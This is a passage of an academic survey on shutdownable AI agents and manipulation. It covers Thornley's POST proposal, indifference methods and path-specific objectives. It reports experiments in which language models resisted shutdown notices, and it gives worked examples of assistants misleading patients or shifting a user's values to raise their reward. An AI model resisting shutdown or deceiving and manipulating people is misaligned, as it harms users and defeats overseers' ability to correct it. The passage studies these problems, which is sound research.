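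Thornley and Thorstad are partly arguing about different standards. Thornley wants assurance that an agent will allow shutdown in all likely circumstances. Thorstad asks whether the theorem is good evidence that agents would resist when it mattered most. Thorstad seems right that it isn't, because so much depends on the manipulation condition, but this gives Thornley none of the assurance he wants.

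Experiments could narrow the disagreement by measuring how much weight agents give to a request and how far that weight carries over to new situations. In the most comprehensive study Thorstad found, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues told thirteen models partway through a set of maths problems that they were about to be shut down. Three of the models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) kept working in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Stronger wording eventually reduced Grok 4's rate to 2 per cent. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that explaining to three leading models how to comply eliminated the resistance.

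Thorstad takes these results to show that clear requests mostly work, and notes that nothing in the task would have caused serious harm. The results also fit Thornley's view, since an agent whose compliance varies so much with the wording does not yet respect requests in general. A more informative experiment would keep the request the same and raise the value of continuing, to find when the agent stops complying. It would also have to cover many kinds of task, and *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for turning any trajectory into a shutdown evaluation, could help with that.

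### Preferences only between histories of the same length

Thornley's own solution gives up completeness and keeps the question of manipulation out of the agent's preferences. He would train agents to have preferences only between histories with the same number of steps before shutdown, a condition he calls "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST). The fact-finding agent would still prefer five facts to four in runs of the same length, but would have no preference between the runs in any of the 36 pairs that combine a short run with a long one.

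He defines preference as a pattern of behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. An agent that lacks a preference is either indifferent or has a preferential gap. If it is indifferent, any improvement to X makes it choose X. If it has a preferential gap, some improvement or worsening of one option still leaves it choosing at random. In Chang's familiar example of a gap, a slightly higher salary doesn't settle the choice between two careers. A large enough salary presumably would, but no improvement, however large, gives a POST agent a preference between histories of different lengths.

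A utility function can't represent gaps like these. If a short run had the same utility as a long run of four facts and also as a long run of five, then four and five facts would have the same utility. We want the agent to spend resources on better results while the button is unpressed, but never on switching between pressed and unpressed. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* argues that we need gaps because complete preferences can't produce both behaviours. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for incomplete preferences, using a model in which the description of each act includes a shutdown instruction.

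POST sorts histories into classes by length and allows comparisons only within a class, much as van Benthem and colleagues compared only histories that agree on a chosen set of sentences. Length is far easier to check than manipulation, because counting the steps before a shutdown doesn't require deciding whether the agent's influence on its user was legitimate.

An agent that chooses between lengths at random might seem likely to resist shutdown at random too. Thornley answers that a competent agent in the real world never gets to choose a length. Whatever it does, each length keeps some probability, so its choices are between lotteries that cover the same lengths. Suppose a badly trained agent cares only about paperclips and faces this choice:

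| | Paperclips if it runs for one step | Paperclips if it runs for two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. But allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip at either length, and resisting only makes the longer run more likely. Thornley proves that a POST agent will allow shutdown here if it also meets some conditions he expects any competent agent to meet. The main one is that it won't give anything up to shift probability between things it has no preference between, just as someone who likes five flavours of ice cream equally wouldn't bribe the seller to rig a free draw. The result, which he calls Neutrality, is that the agent chooses one act over another if it is at least as good at every possible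 length and better at some length.

Neutrality prevents resistance only when resisting uses resources the agent could have put toward its goals. Thornley thinks it almost always does. One exception arises when surviving an attempt to resist would show the agent that it is more powerful than it thought. If the agent in the table therefore expected 10 paperclips instead of 2 from resisting and running for two steps, neither act would be at least as good as the other at both lengths, so Neutrality wouldn't apply. Thornley expects such cases to matter little in practice, partly because succeeding with hardly any effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting.

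### Training with a count of steps

To train an agent this way, designers put it through a series of runs in environments that look identical, and reduce its reward for repeating a length it has already chosen. The reward for collecting coins worth c is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here i is the number of the current run, a is how many earlier runs had the same length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most the agent could have collected at that length, and λ is a constant such as 0.9. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in its first two runs. In the third run, choosing it again multiplies the reward by 0.9, while choosing the short one multiplies it by about 1.11. The agent can't remember its earlier runs, so it can't alternate between the lengths, and its best strategy is to choose one at random and then collect as much as possible.

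Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024, final version 2025) found in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* that simple agents in a small grid world learned to do both. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on many grids and tested them on 200 new ones. Agents trained with this reward collected about 74 per cent of the coins available at the length they chose. Agents trained with an ordinary reward collected 64 to 67 per cent and always chose the same length in a given grid. Random choice may have helped by making the agents less likely to memorise the training grids.

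The June 2026 update of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports results for two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Before training, Qwen chose the longer history 99.5 per cent of the time. After training, both models chose it about half the time on kinds of task they hadn't been trained on.

The researchers also tested whether the models would give up points to influence when they were shut down, which they hadn't been trained to avoid. In one question, a model is drafting a speech for a mayor. It has a 60 per cent chance of being shut down early with a score of 4, and a 40 per cent chance of being shut down late with a score of 9. It can reduce the chance of early shutdown to 30 per cent, but this takes time and lowers both scores by a point. Influencing the shutdown raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5, but a neutral agent would refuse. On 500 such questions, training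 reduced the average probability of influencing the shutdown from 62 to 30 per cent for Qwen and from 42 to 23 per cent for Llama.

That is a large change from indirect training, but Neutrality requires a probability of zero. Llama also overgeneralised, becoming reluctant to influence the shutdown even when doing so would have raised its score at both lengths. The researchers have not yet tested the main claim in the proposal's favour, that POST is easier to instil reliably than human values.

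### What neutrality costs

Neutral agents can be reckless. In Thornley's example, an agent that cares only about its user's bank balance can earn $1 by working or $2 by stealing. If it is still running at the next step, it will earn another $100. It has a 99 per cent chance of still running if it works, but only 1 per cent if it steals. The expected gain is $100 from working and $3 from stealing. A neutral agent steals anyway, because stealing earns more if it is shut down ($2 rather than $1) and also if it keeps running ($102 rather than $101).

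Thorstad compares this to the bad argument that you shouldn't pay tax because, whether or not you go to jail, you will be richer if you didn't pay. He also objects to measuring usefulness separately for each run length. If a short run offers 2 coins and a long one 1,000, an agent that picks between them at random and collects every coin in the run it picks gets a perfect score, though it averages only 501 coins.

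Thornley accepts that the theft is a real drawback, but replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down, after which they can retrain it to count theft as a loss. They still have to teach it which differences matter morally, but they get more than one attempt. He also argues that neutral agents can be patient. Under some further conditions, they add up the utility they would get at each length, however probable that length is. An agent that can have either $1 at the first step and nothing later, or nothing at first and $3 later, compares 1 + 1 with 0 + 3 and waits for the $3.

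*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* raises a different difficulty. Suppose the button would be pressed in half of all cases, and the agent could commit in advance to swapping the halves, so that the button was pressed only in the cases where it otherwise wouldn't have been. The chance of a press would still be one half. If the swap also gave better results in the unpressed cases, an agent with gaps could count it as an improvement, even though people would have lost all control of the button. Thornley concedes that neutral agents can have such incentives, but he expects them to matter little, because the agent would have to commit itself in advance and doing so would use up resources.

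POST also doesn't determine whether misleading a patient makes her recovery worse, because it barely constrains preferences between histories of the same length. But Thornley credits Zhi-Xuan and colleagues with the idea that similar conditions could help wherever we want an agent to have preferences within certain groups of histories and none between them. We could try grouping histories by whether the patient agrees to surgery.

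The assistant that tracks only recovery misled the patient because misled patients agree to surgery more often. In the earlier causal model, she has a 90 per cent chance of recovery with surgery and a 40 per cent chance without it, whatever the assistant told her. A neutral assistant would compare misleading her with not misleading her separately for each decision, and find that misleading her gained nothing in either case. If misleading her took any extra effort, the neutral assistant would be honest, even though it had never learned that deception matters. But it would also have no reason to make an effort to tell her that surgery would more than double her chance of recovery, since that too could help her only by changing her decision.

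## Comparing a history with its unmanipulated counterpart

Thornley's indifference condition compares histories that differ only in whether the agent interfered with the button. Such pairs are hard to find in the patient's case, because misleading advice usually changes what she does next. The instruction to treat two histories as "the same apart from manipulation" can therefore be read in at least three natural ways, which pair the histories differently.

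### Three ways to remove the misleading advice

The patient in the first section received misleading advice, had surgery and recovered. We have already compared her history with two in which the advice was honest. One keeps every other feature the same, and the other follows what would have happened after honest advice. A third comparison matches only the final state, which here includes her health and the day of the appointment but not her treatment.

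| Meaning of "the same apart from manipulation" | Honest history to compare |
|---|---|
| The final state is the same | She recovers, with or without surgery |
| Every other feature is the same | She has surgery and recovers |
| Events follow from honest advice | She declines surgery and stays ill |

When we match histories by their final states, the misled history has two honest counterparts, one with surgery and one without. If we compare it with the one without surgery, we blame the misleading advice for the pain of an operation as well as for the deception.

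If we hold every other feature fixed, each history in which the patient is misled has exactly one unmanipulated counterpart. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) uses this pairing to make an agent indifferent to an event. It describes a world by a list of physical variables and gives the same utility to two worlds that differ only in the variable recording the event. The event in the paper is a matter of chance, such as whether a random device lets a shutdown signal through a wire. If we treat misleading advice the same way, recovery is worth 1 and illness 0.2, whether or not the patient was misled. The assistant will then mislead the patient whenever that makes recovery more likely, because deception no longer lowers the utility of either outcome.

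Working out what would have happened without the manipulation is harder, because the features of a history don't determine the answer. Suppose that at another hospital 40 of every 100 patients agree to surgery after honest advice and 90 after misleading advice. If everyone who would agree after honest advice would also agree after misleading advice, then 40 of those 90 would have agreed anyway, so a misled patient who agreed had a 4 in 9 chance of agreeing after honest advice too. But if some patients would agree only after honest advice, the chance could be as low as 3 in 9. Even a perfect experiment can't determine the exact chance, because nobody can give the same patient both kinds of advice at the same moment.

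### Leaving out one causal route

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use the third kind of comparison to remove an agent's reason to influence people. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and if deliberate attempts to change it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example, since it may be unethical to rank them at all. The agent then maximises only the effects of its acts that don't pass through the delicate part. The score of an act a is

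E[U(a, Z_ā)]

where U is utility, ā is a default act, and Z_ā is the value that the delicate variables would have had if the agent had chosen ā.

Suppose the chance of recovery at the second hospital is 0.8 with surgery and 0.6 without, whatever the assistant says. Honest advice leads 40 per cent of patients to agree to surgery, and misleading advice leads 90 per cent to agree. An assistant that tracks only recovery scores honest advice at 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.68 and misleading advice at 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.78, so it chooses to mislead. If the patient's decision is instead the delicate variable and honest advice is the default, the assistant must evaluate both kinds of advice as if 40 per cent of patients would agree to surgery. Both then score 0.68, and the assistant gains nothing by misleading patients.

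Like Thornley's neutral agents, this assistant ignores the benefits of explaining things well. Suppose it could give its honest advice more clearly, and 70 per cent of patients would then agree.

| Advice | Chance of surgery | True chance of recovery | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Clearer and honest | 0.7 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Misleading | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

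The clearer advice would help six more patients in every hundred to recover, but the assistant has no reason to give it.

A tie also gives the assistant no reason to avoid misleading people. If the hospital adds a bonus of 0.001 for short consultations, and misleading advice is quicker, the assistant will mislead every patient. It will do the same if misleading advice helps by a route that the designers didn't cut. Suppose false optimism raises the chance of recovery after surgery from 0.8 to 0.82. Misleading advice then scores 0.4 × 0.82 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.688, slightly more than honest advice. To make misleading count as bad, designers have to include it in the description of the outcome, as Machina's mother does with the coin toss.

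Designers could try to keep the benefit of clear advice by treating only the patient's false beliefs as delicate. Clearer advice would then score 0.74 and misleading advice 0.68. But to exclude effects that pass through false beliefs and still count those that pass through accurate ones, designers must already be able to tell misleading someone from informing her. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that choosing what to treat as delicate is a complicated ethical decision.

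A small simulation also shows how such an agent treats changes it didn't cause. The agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts, and earns 1 for going the long way or 10 for going the short way. A person is standing on the short way, and the agent can push them into a river to get past. An ordinary agent does this. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent takes the long way, because its objective is calculated as if the person will stay where they are. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short way. Similarly, an assistant built like this would act on the patient's false belief if someone else had caused it, and would have no reason to correct it.

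There are three ways to choose the values that the delicate variables would have had: simulate a default policy that the designers trust, predict how the variables usually change, or freeze them at their present values. The patient hasn't agreed to surgery when she arrives, so freezing her decision would give every kind of advice a score of 0.6. Simulating a default policy is the most principled choice, but it needs a good model of the patient. Experiments alone can't measure the effects the method needs beyond one step ahead.

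Even a perfect estimate would remove only the agent's reason to exert influence, and some influence would remain. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated recommender system whose users grow more interested in whatever they see. Treating users' preferences as delicate made them change more slowly, without a meaningful loss of accuracy. But preferences changed even when the recommendations were random. The method is therefore safe only where unintended influence does little harm, which is hard to prove.

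### Compensating the agent

An older method, utility indifference, adds a reward that cancels whatever the agent would gain from an event. At the second hospital, the assistant receives a reward of 0.8 if the patient chooses surgery and 0.6 if she declines. If the designers add 0.2 whenever she declines, the assistant receives 0.8 either way and gains nothing by changing her mind.

Armstrong extends the method to an agent whose objective people may replace. When the objective changes from u to v, the agent's reward becomes

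v − E(v | the change happens) + E(u | the change fails)

Suppose the agent expects 10 from carrying on with u and 4 from pursuing v after the change. Its new reward is v − 4 + 10, which it expects to be 10, so it has no reason to block the change or to bring it about. Afterwards the two constants are fixed, and it maximises v. But before the change it would give up anything it might value later for a tiny gain now. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) add in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* that the compensation is unstable, because the agent would lose nothing by deleting it.

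A compensated agent also fails to prepare. Suppose the assistant could order a drug that raises the chance of recovery without surgery from 0.6 to 0.7. The compensation for declining would fall from 0.2 to 0.1, so the total would stay at 0.8. If ordering the drug takes any effort, the assistant won't order it, even though many patients will decline surgery and need it. In the shutdown case, the agent similarly has no reason to keep its off switch working, or to avoid creating other agents that nobody can switch off.

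Causal indifference fixes this. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) explain that the agent chooses as if something outside the model set the person's decision, with a fixed weight on each option. If agreeing and declining each have a weight of one half, the drug adds 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 to the assistant's score, so the assistant will order it if doing so lowers the score by less than 0.05. It still gains nothing by changing her decision. They classify this method as a special case of a path-specific objective, in which the designers cut the route from the agent's first act to the person's instruction.

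Neither method gives the agent a reason to keep people well informed. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, a person wants an AI system to shut down half the time. Without manipulation, she asks for it exactly when she wants it. Manipulation can stop her from asking, and it also brings the system some extra reward unrelated to her request. Both methods disregard the effect on her request, so the system manipulates her to get the extra reward. It then obeys every instruction she gives, but she sometimes doesn't ask for a shutdown when she needs one. Her expected utility is −0.25, whereas it would have been 0 if the system had shut down every time.

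Designers can instead base the reward on what would have happened under a default policy. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a robot at a concert that is supposed to give wristbands to adults and later sell drinks to anyone wearing one. Half the visitors are adults, but two-thirds look like adults, and a human checks one visitor in a hundred. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses 1 if a check reveals a mistake. It gives wristbands to everyone because its expected reward is then 0.99 per visitor, compared with about 0.50 if it gives them only to people who look like adults.

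The remedy is to reward the robot for each drink according to whether the visitor would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked identification. Handing out extra wristbands can't change that, so the robot serves only visitors it believes are adults. But the actual wristband no longer affects the reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that this makes the method unsuitable when people want to use an event, such as getting a wristband, to control the agent. An assistant rewarded for following the decision a patient would have made after honest advice would have no reason to follow the decision she actually made.

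### Definitions of manipulation

All these methods need somebody to identify the influence that the agent should ignore. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) review earlier definitions of manipulation and sort their elements into incentives, intent, covertness and harm. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulative behaviour in language models, defines manipulation as strategic, covert influence that interferes with rational deliberation and serves the manipulator's goals. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts often use "manipulation" to mean influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding. Neither of these later definitions requires the person to end up worse off.

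In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define manipulation as deliberately bypassing a person's capacity to reason. They hold that this always harms her by disrespecting her autonomy, even if the result is good for her. They contrast their approach with Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

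| Ingredient | What somebody has to find out | Is a moral judgement needed first? |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Whether influencing the person raises the system's reward | No |
| Intent | Whether the system plans for that influence | No, if tests of its behaviour can show it |
| Covertness | What the person doesn't know about the influence | Partly, to decide which ignorance counts |
| Harm | Whether the influence makes her worse off or wrongs her | Yes |

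A system has an incentive if a causal route runs from its act, through the person, to its reward. A learner can look for such a route without any moral input, but at the second hospital it will find the same route for misleading advice and for clear explanations, because both raise the assistant's score by changing the patient's decision. Carroll and colleagues also point out that a system with random settings could manipulate someone by accident, without any incentive.

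Intent is harder to observe. Under their definition, a system has intent if we can understand it as planning for how its behaviour affects some objective. One promising test is to change the behaviour's consequences and see whether the behaviour changes. If frightening advice began to put patients off surgery and the assistant switched to false reassurance, it would seem to have been planning around their reactions. When no such test is available, *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that we could attribute intent based on the designers' aims, the product's purpose, the user's aims or the foreseeable effects. Choosing among these is partly a decision about whom to hold responsible, so it isn't purely factual.

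Covertness seems easier to measure, and Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably requires it. They count influence as persuasion if the person knows about it and accepts it, and as coercion if she knows about it but does not accept it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) objects that a guilt trip can be manipulative even when everyone can see what is going on. It is also unclear how much a person must know before the influence stops being covert. A patient might know that she is talking to an AI system but not that its developers trained it to maximise recoveries. She might know both and still not notice that it has left out a treatment.

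Judging whether someone bypassed another person's reasoning requires a standard of good reasoning. For example, graphic pictures of diseased lungs may give a smoker no new information, but many people don't consider them manipulative.

Whether an act is harmful depends most directly on values, but also on the choice of counterpart. Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition under which an act is harmful if and only if the person would have been better off overall without it. By this definition, the assistant did not harm the misled patient who recovered, because honest advice would have left her worse off. Akbulut and colleagues would still say that the assistant manipulated her if it deliberately bypassed her reasoning. A learner that relied on the definition of harm above would ignore the deception whenever it turned out well for the patient.

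How often a model uses manipulative cues doesn't tell us much about how much it changes people's beliefs or behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, and found that the first did not consistently predict the second. Participants discussed policy, finance or health with Gemini 3 Pro, or read information cards instead. Designers who penalise manipulative cues may therefore do little to reduce a model's influence, and those who measure only its influence may miss many attempts to manipulate.

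*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) suggests first identifying manipulation by a set of features, not all of which must be present in each case, and then evaluating it. This would suit a value learner, which could record that an influence was hidden before learning how much people mind. But one of the features is whether an act undermines autonomy, so identifying manipulation already involves a value judgment. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (July 2026) reported that current frameworks still can't reliably distinguish between helpful support, legitimate persuasion and manipulation.

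### A learner that can influence its teachers

If designers can't supply the missing moral judgements, a value learner has to get them from people, and it may influence those people before they answer. Armstrong uses the term "motivated value selection" for cases where an agent's present values affect which values it learns next. The agent could question people when they are tired, ask leading questions, or choose a version of a moral dilemma that tends to produce an answer that suits its present values.

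His example comes from a comedy sketch. An agent thinks it equally likely that it ought to bake cakes and that it ought to kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which is right before acting. Suppose it judges its later acts by its present, mixed values. Asking then has an expected value of 0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 3) = 1. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it avoids asking. The agent doesn't make this mistake if it judges each possible future by the values it would have learned there, because asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

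This correction fails if the agent can predict the answer. If it knows that people will say "cake", asking leads to one cake, worth 1, while staying ignorant is still worth 1.5. Armstrong therefore adds a condition he calls conservation of expected ethics. Under this condition, no act may change the expected probability that a given view is right, so an agent that knows people will say "cake" must already believe them.

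The condition must also hold given any further fact. Suppose the agent can produce three of one thing but only one of the other, and someone is about to tell it that the harder option is right. This leaves each view at 50 per cent but reduces what the agent expects to achieve from 1.5 to 1, so the agent would rather not be told. Requiring the condition to hold given each fact removes that motive. In the patient's case, the full condition would stop the assistant from gaining by phrasing a question so that she was bound to say she didn't mind being misled. Armstrong admits that it isn't clear how to build such an agent, and that the condition may be too strict to be useful.

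The condition assumes that the right values are there to be discovered, but a person's values can really change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by giving a person a different reward function in each state of mind. In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He values this at −100 at first, but it turns him into a believer who values it at 100. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximizes the total will convert him.

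Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence on Bob can seem desirable if we tell a different story with the same numbers, even though we may feel sure that his original values should count in the conspiracy theory example. For instance, the system might be a therapist, and Bob might dread the first session but be glad of the rest. No rule that uses only the numbers can permit the therapy and forbid the conspiracy theories, because the numbers are identical in both cases.

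They compare eight objectives, which differ in whose evaluation counts.

| Objective | Values used to evaluate what happens | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's values at each moment | It can pay to give her values that are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Her values at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Her values at the start | It can lock in values she would have outgrown |
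| Natural-shifts reward | The values she would have had without the system | It gives up on helping her to improve them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her values at each moment, if they develop as they would have without the system | It often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Her present values, looking one step ahead | It limits what the system can do, and can still favour clickbait |
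| Privileged reward | One set of values that designers consider correct | Designers have to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set of values she could come to have | A single dissenting set can rule out everything but inaction |

The choice matters for the patient at the second hospital. With the utilities used earlier, honest advice is worth 0.68 × 1 + 0.32 × 0.2 = 0.744 to her, and misleading advice is worth 0.78 × 0.8 + 0.22 × 0 = 0.624. Suppose the assistant can mislead her and then persuade her not to mind, so that she values recovery at 1 and illness at 0.2 whatever it told her. By her final values, misleading advice is worth 0.78 × 1 + 0.22 × 0.2 = 0.824, so an assistant that uses final reward will mislead her and then persuade her not to mind. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots resembles final reward, because people judge answers after reading them.

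Initial reward prevents this, since the value of misleading her stays at 0.624. But it works only if the assistant learns her values before anyone interferes with them. If an earlier assistant had already persuaded her not to mind, initial reward would favour misleading her and, if she began to have doubts, restoring that attitude. Asking her again every month might not help, because she would repeat what the earlier assistant had taught her.

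An objective that refers to what would have happened without the system needs a definition of doing nothing. For a recommender, that could mean random recommendations, a list in date order, a competitor's product or no platform at all. The way a person's values would develop without the system isn't always good, either. If a salesman would have talked a patient into an unnecessary operation, an assistant required to leave her values as they would have been couldn't warn her.

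ParetoUD permits a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of values the person could come to have. It then rules out any permitted policy if another is at least as good by every set of values and better by at least one. Suppose that 30 per cent of patients would have surgery without any advice. The chance of recovery would then be 0.66, so doing nothing would be worth 0.66 × 1 + 0.34 × 0.2 = 0.728. Honest advice is worth 0.744, so it passes whether or not the assistant could persuade the patient not to mind deception. Misleading advice fails because it is worth only 0.624 by the patient's original values.

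This result seems right, but it depends on how persuasive the assistant is. If the assistant could also make her resent frank advice enough to lower its value by 0.1, honest advice would be worth 0.644 by the resulting values and would fail too. The assistant would then have to say nothing, because of values it could give her but never would. A designer could exclude those values as the product of manipulation, but would need a definition of manipulation.

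One partial remedy, suggested in the 2023 review by Carroll and colleagues, is to ask users in advance how they would like a system to affect them, and afterwards whether they approve of the change. A patient could say before her consultation whether the assistant may frighten her if this would improve her chances. If she says no beforehand and yes afterwards, her approval doesn't settle the matter, because the influence may have caused it. Requiring approval both times would block the persuasion described above, but it would also block a therapist whose patients are grateful only later.
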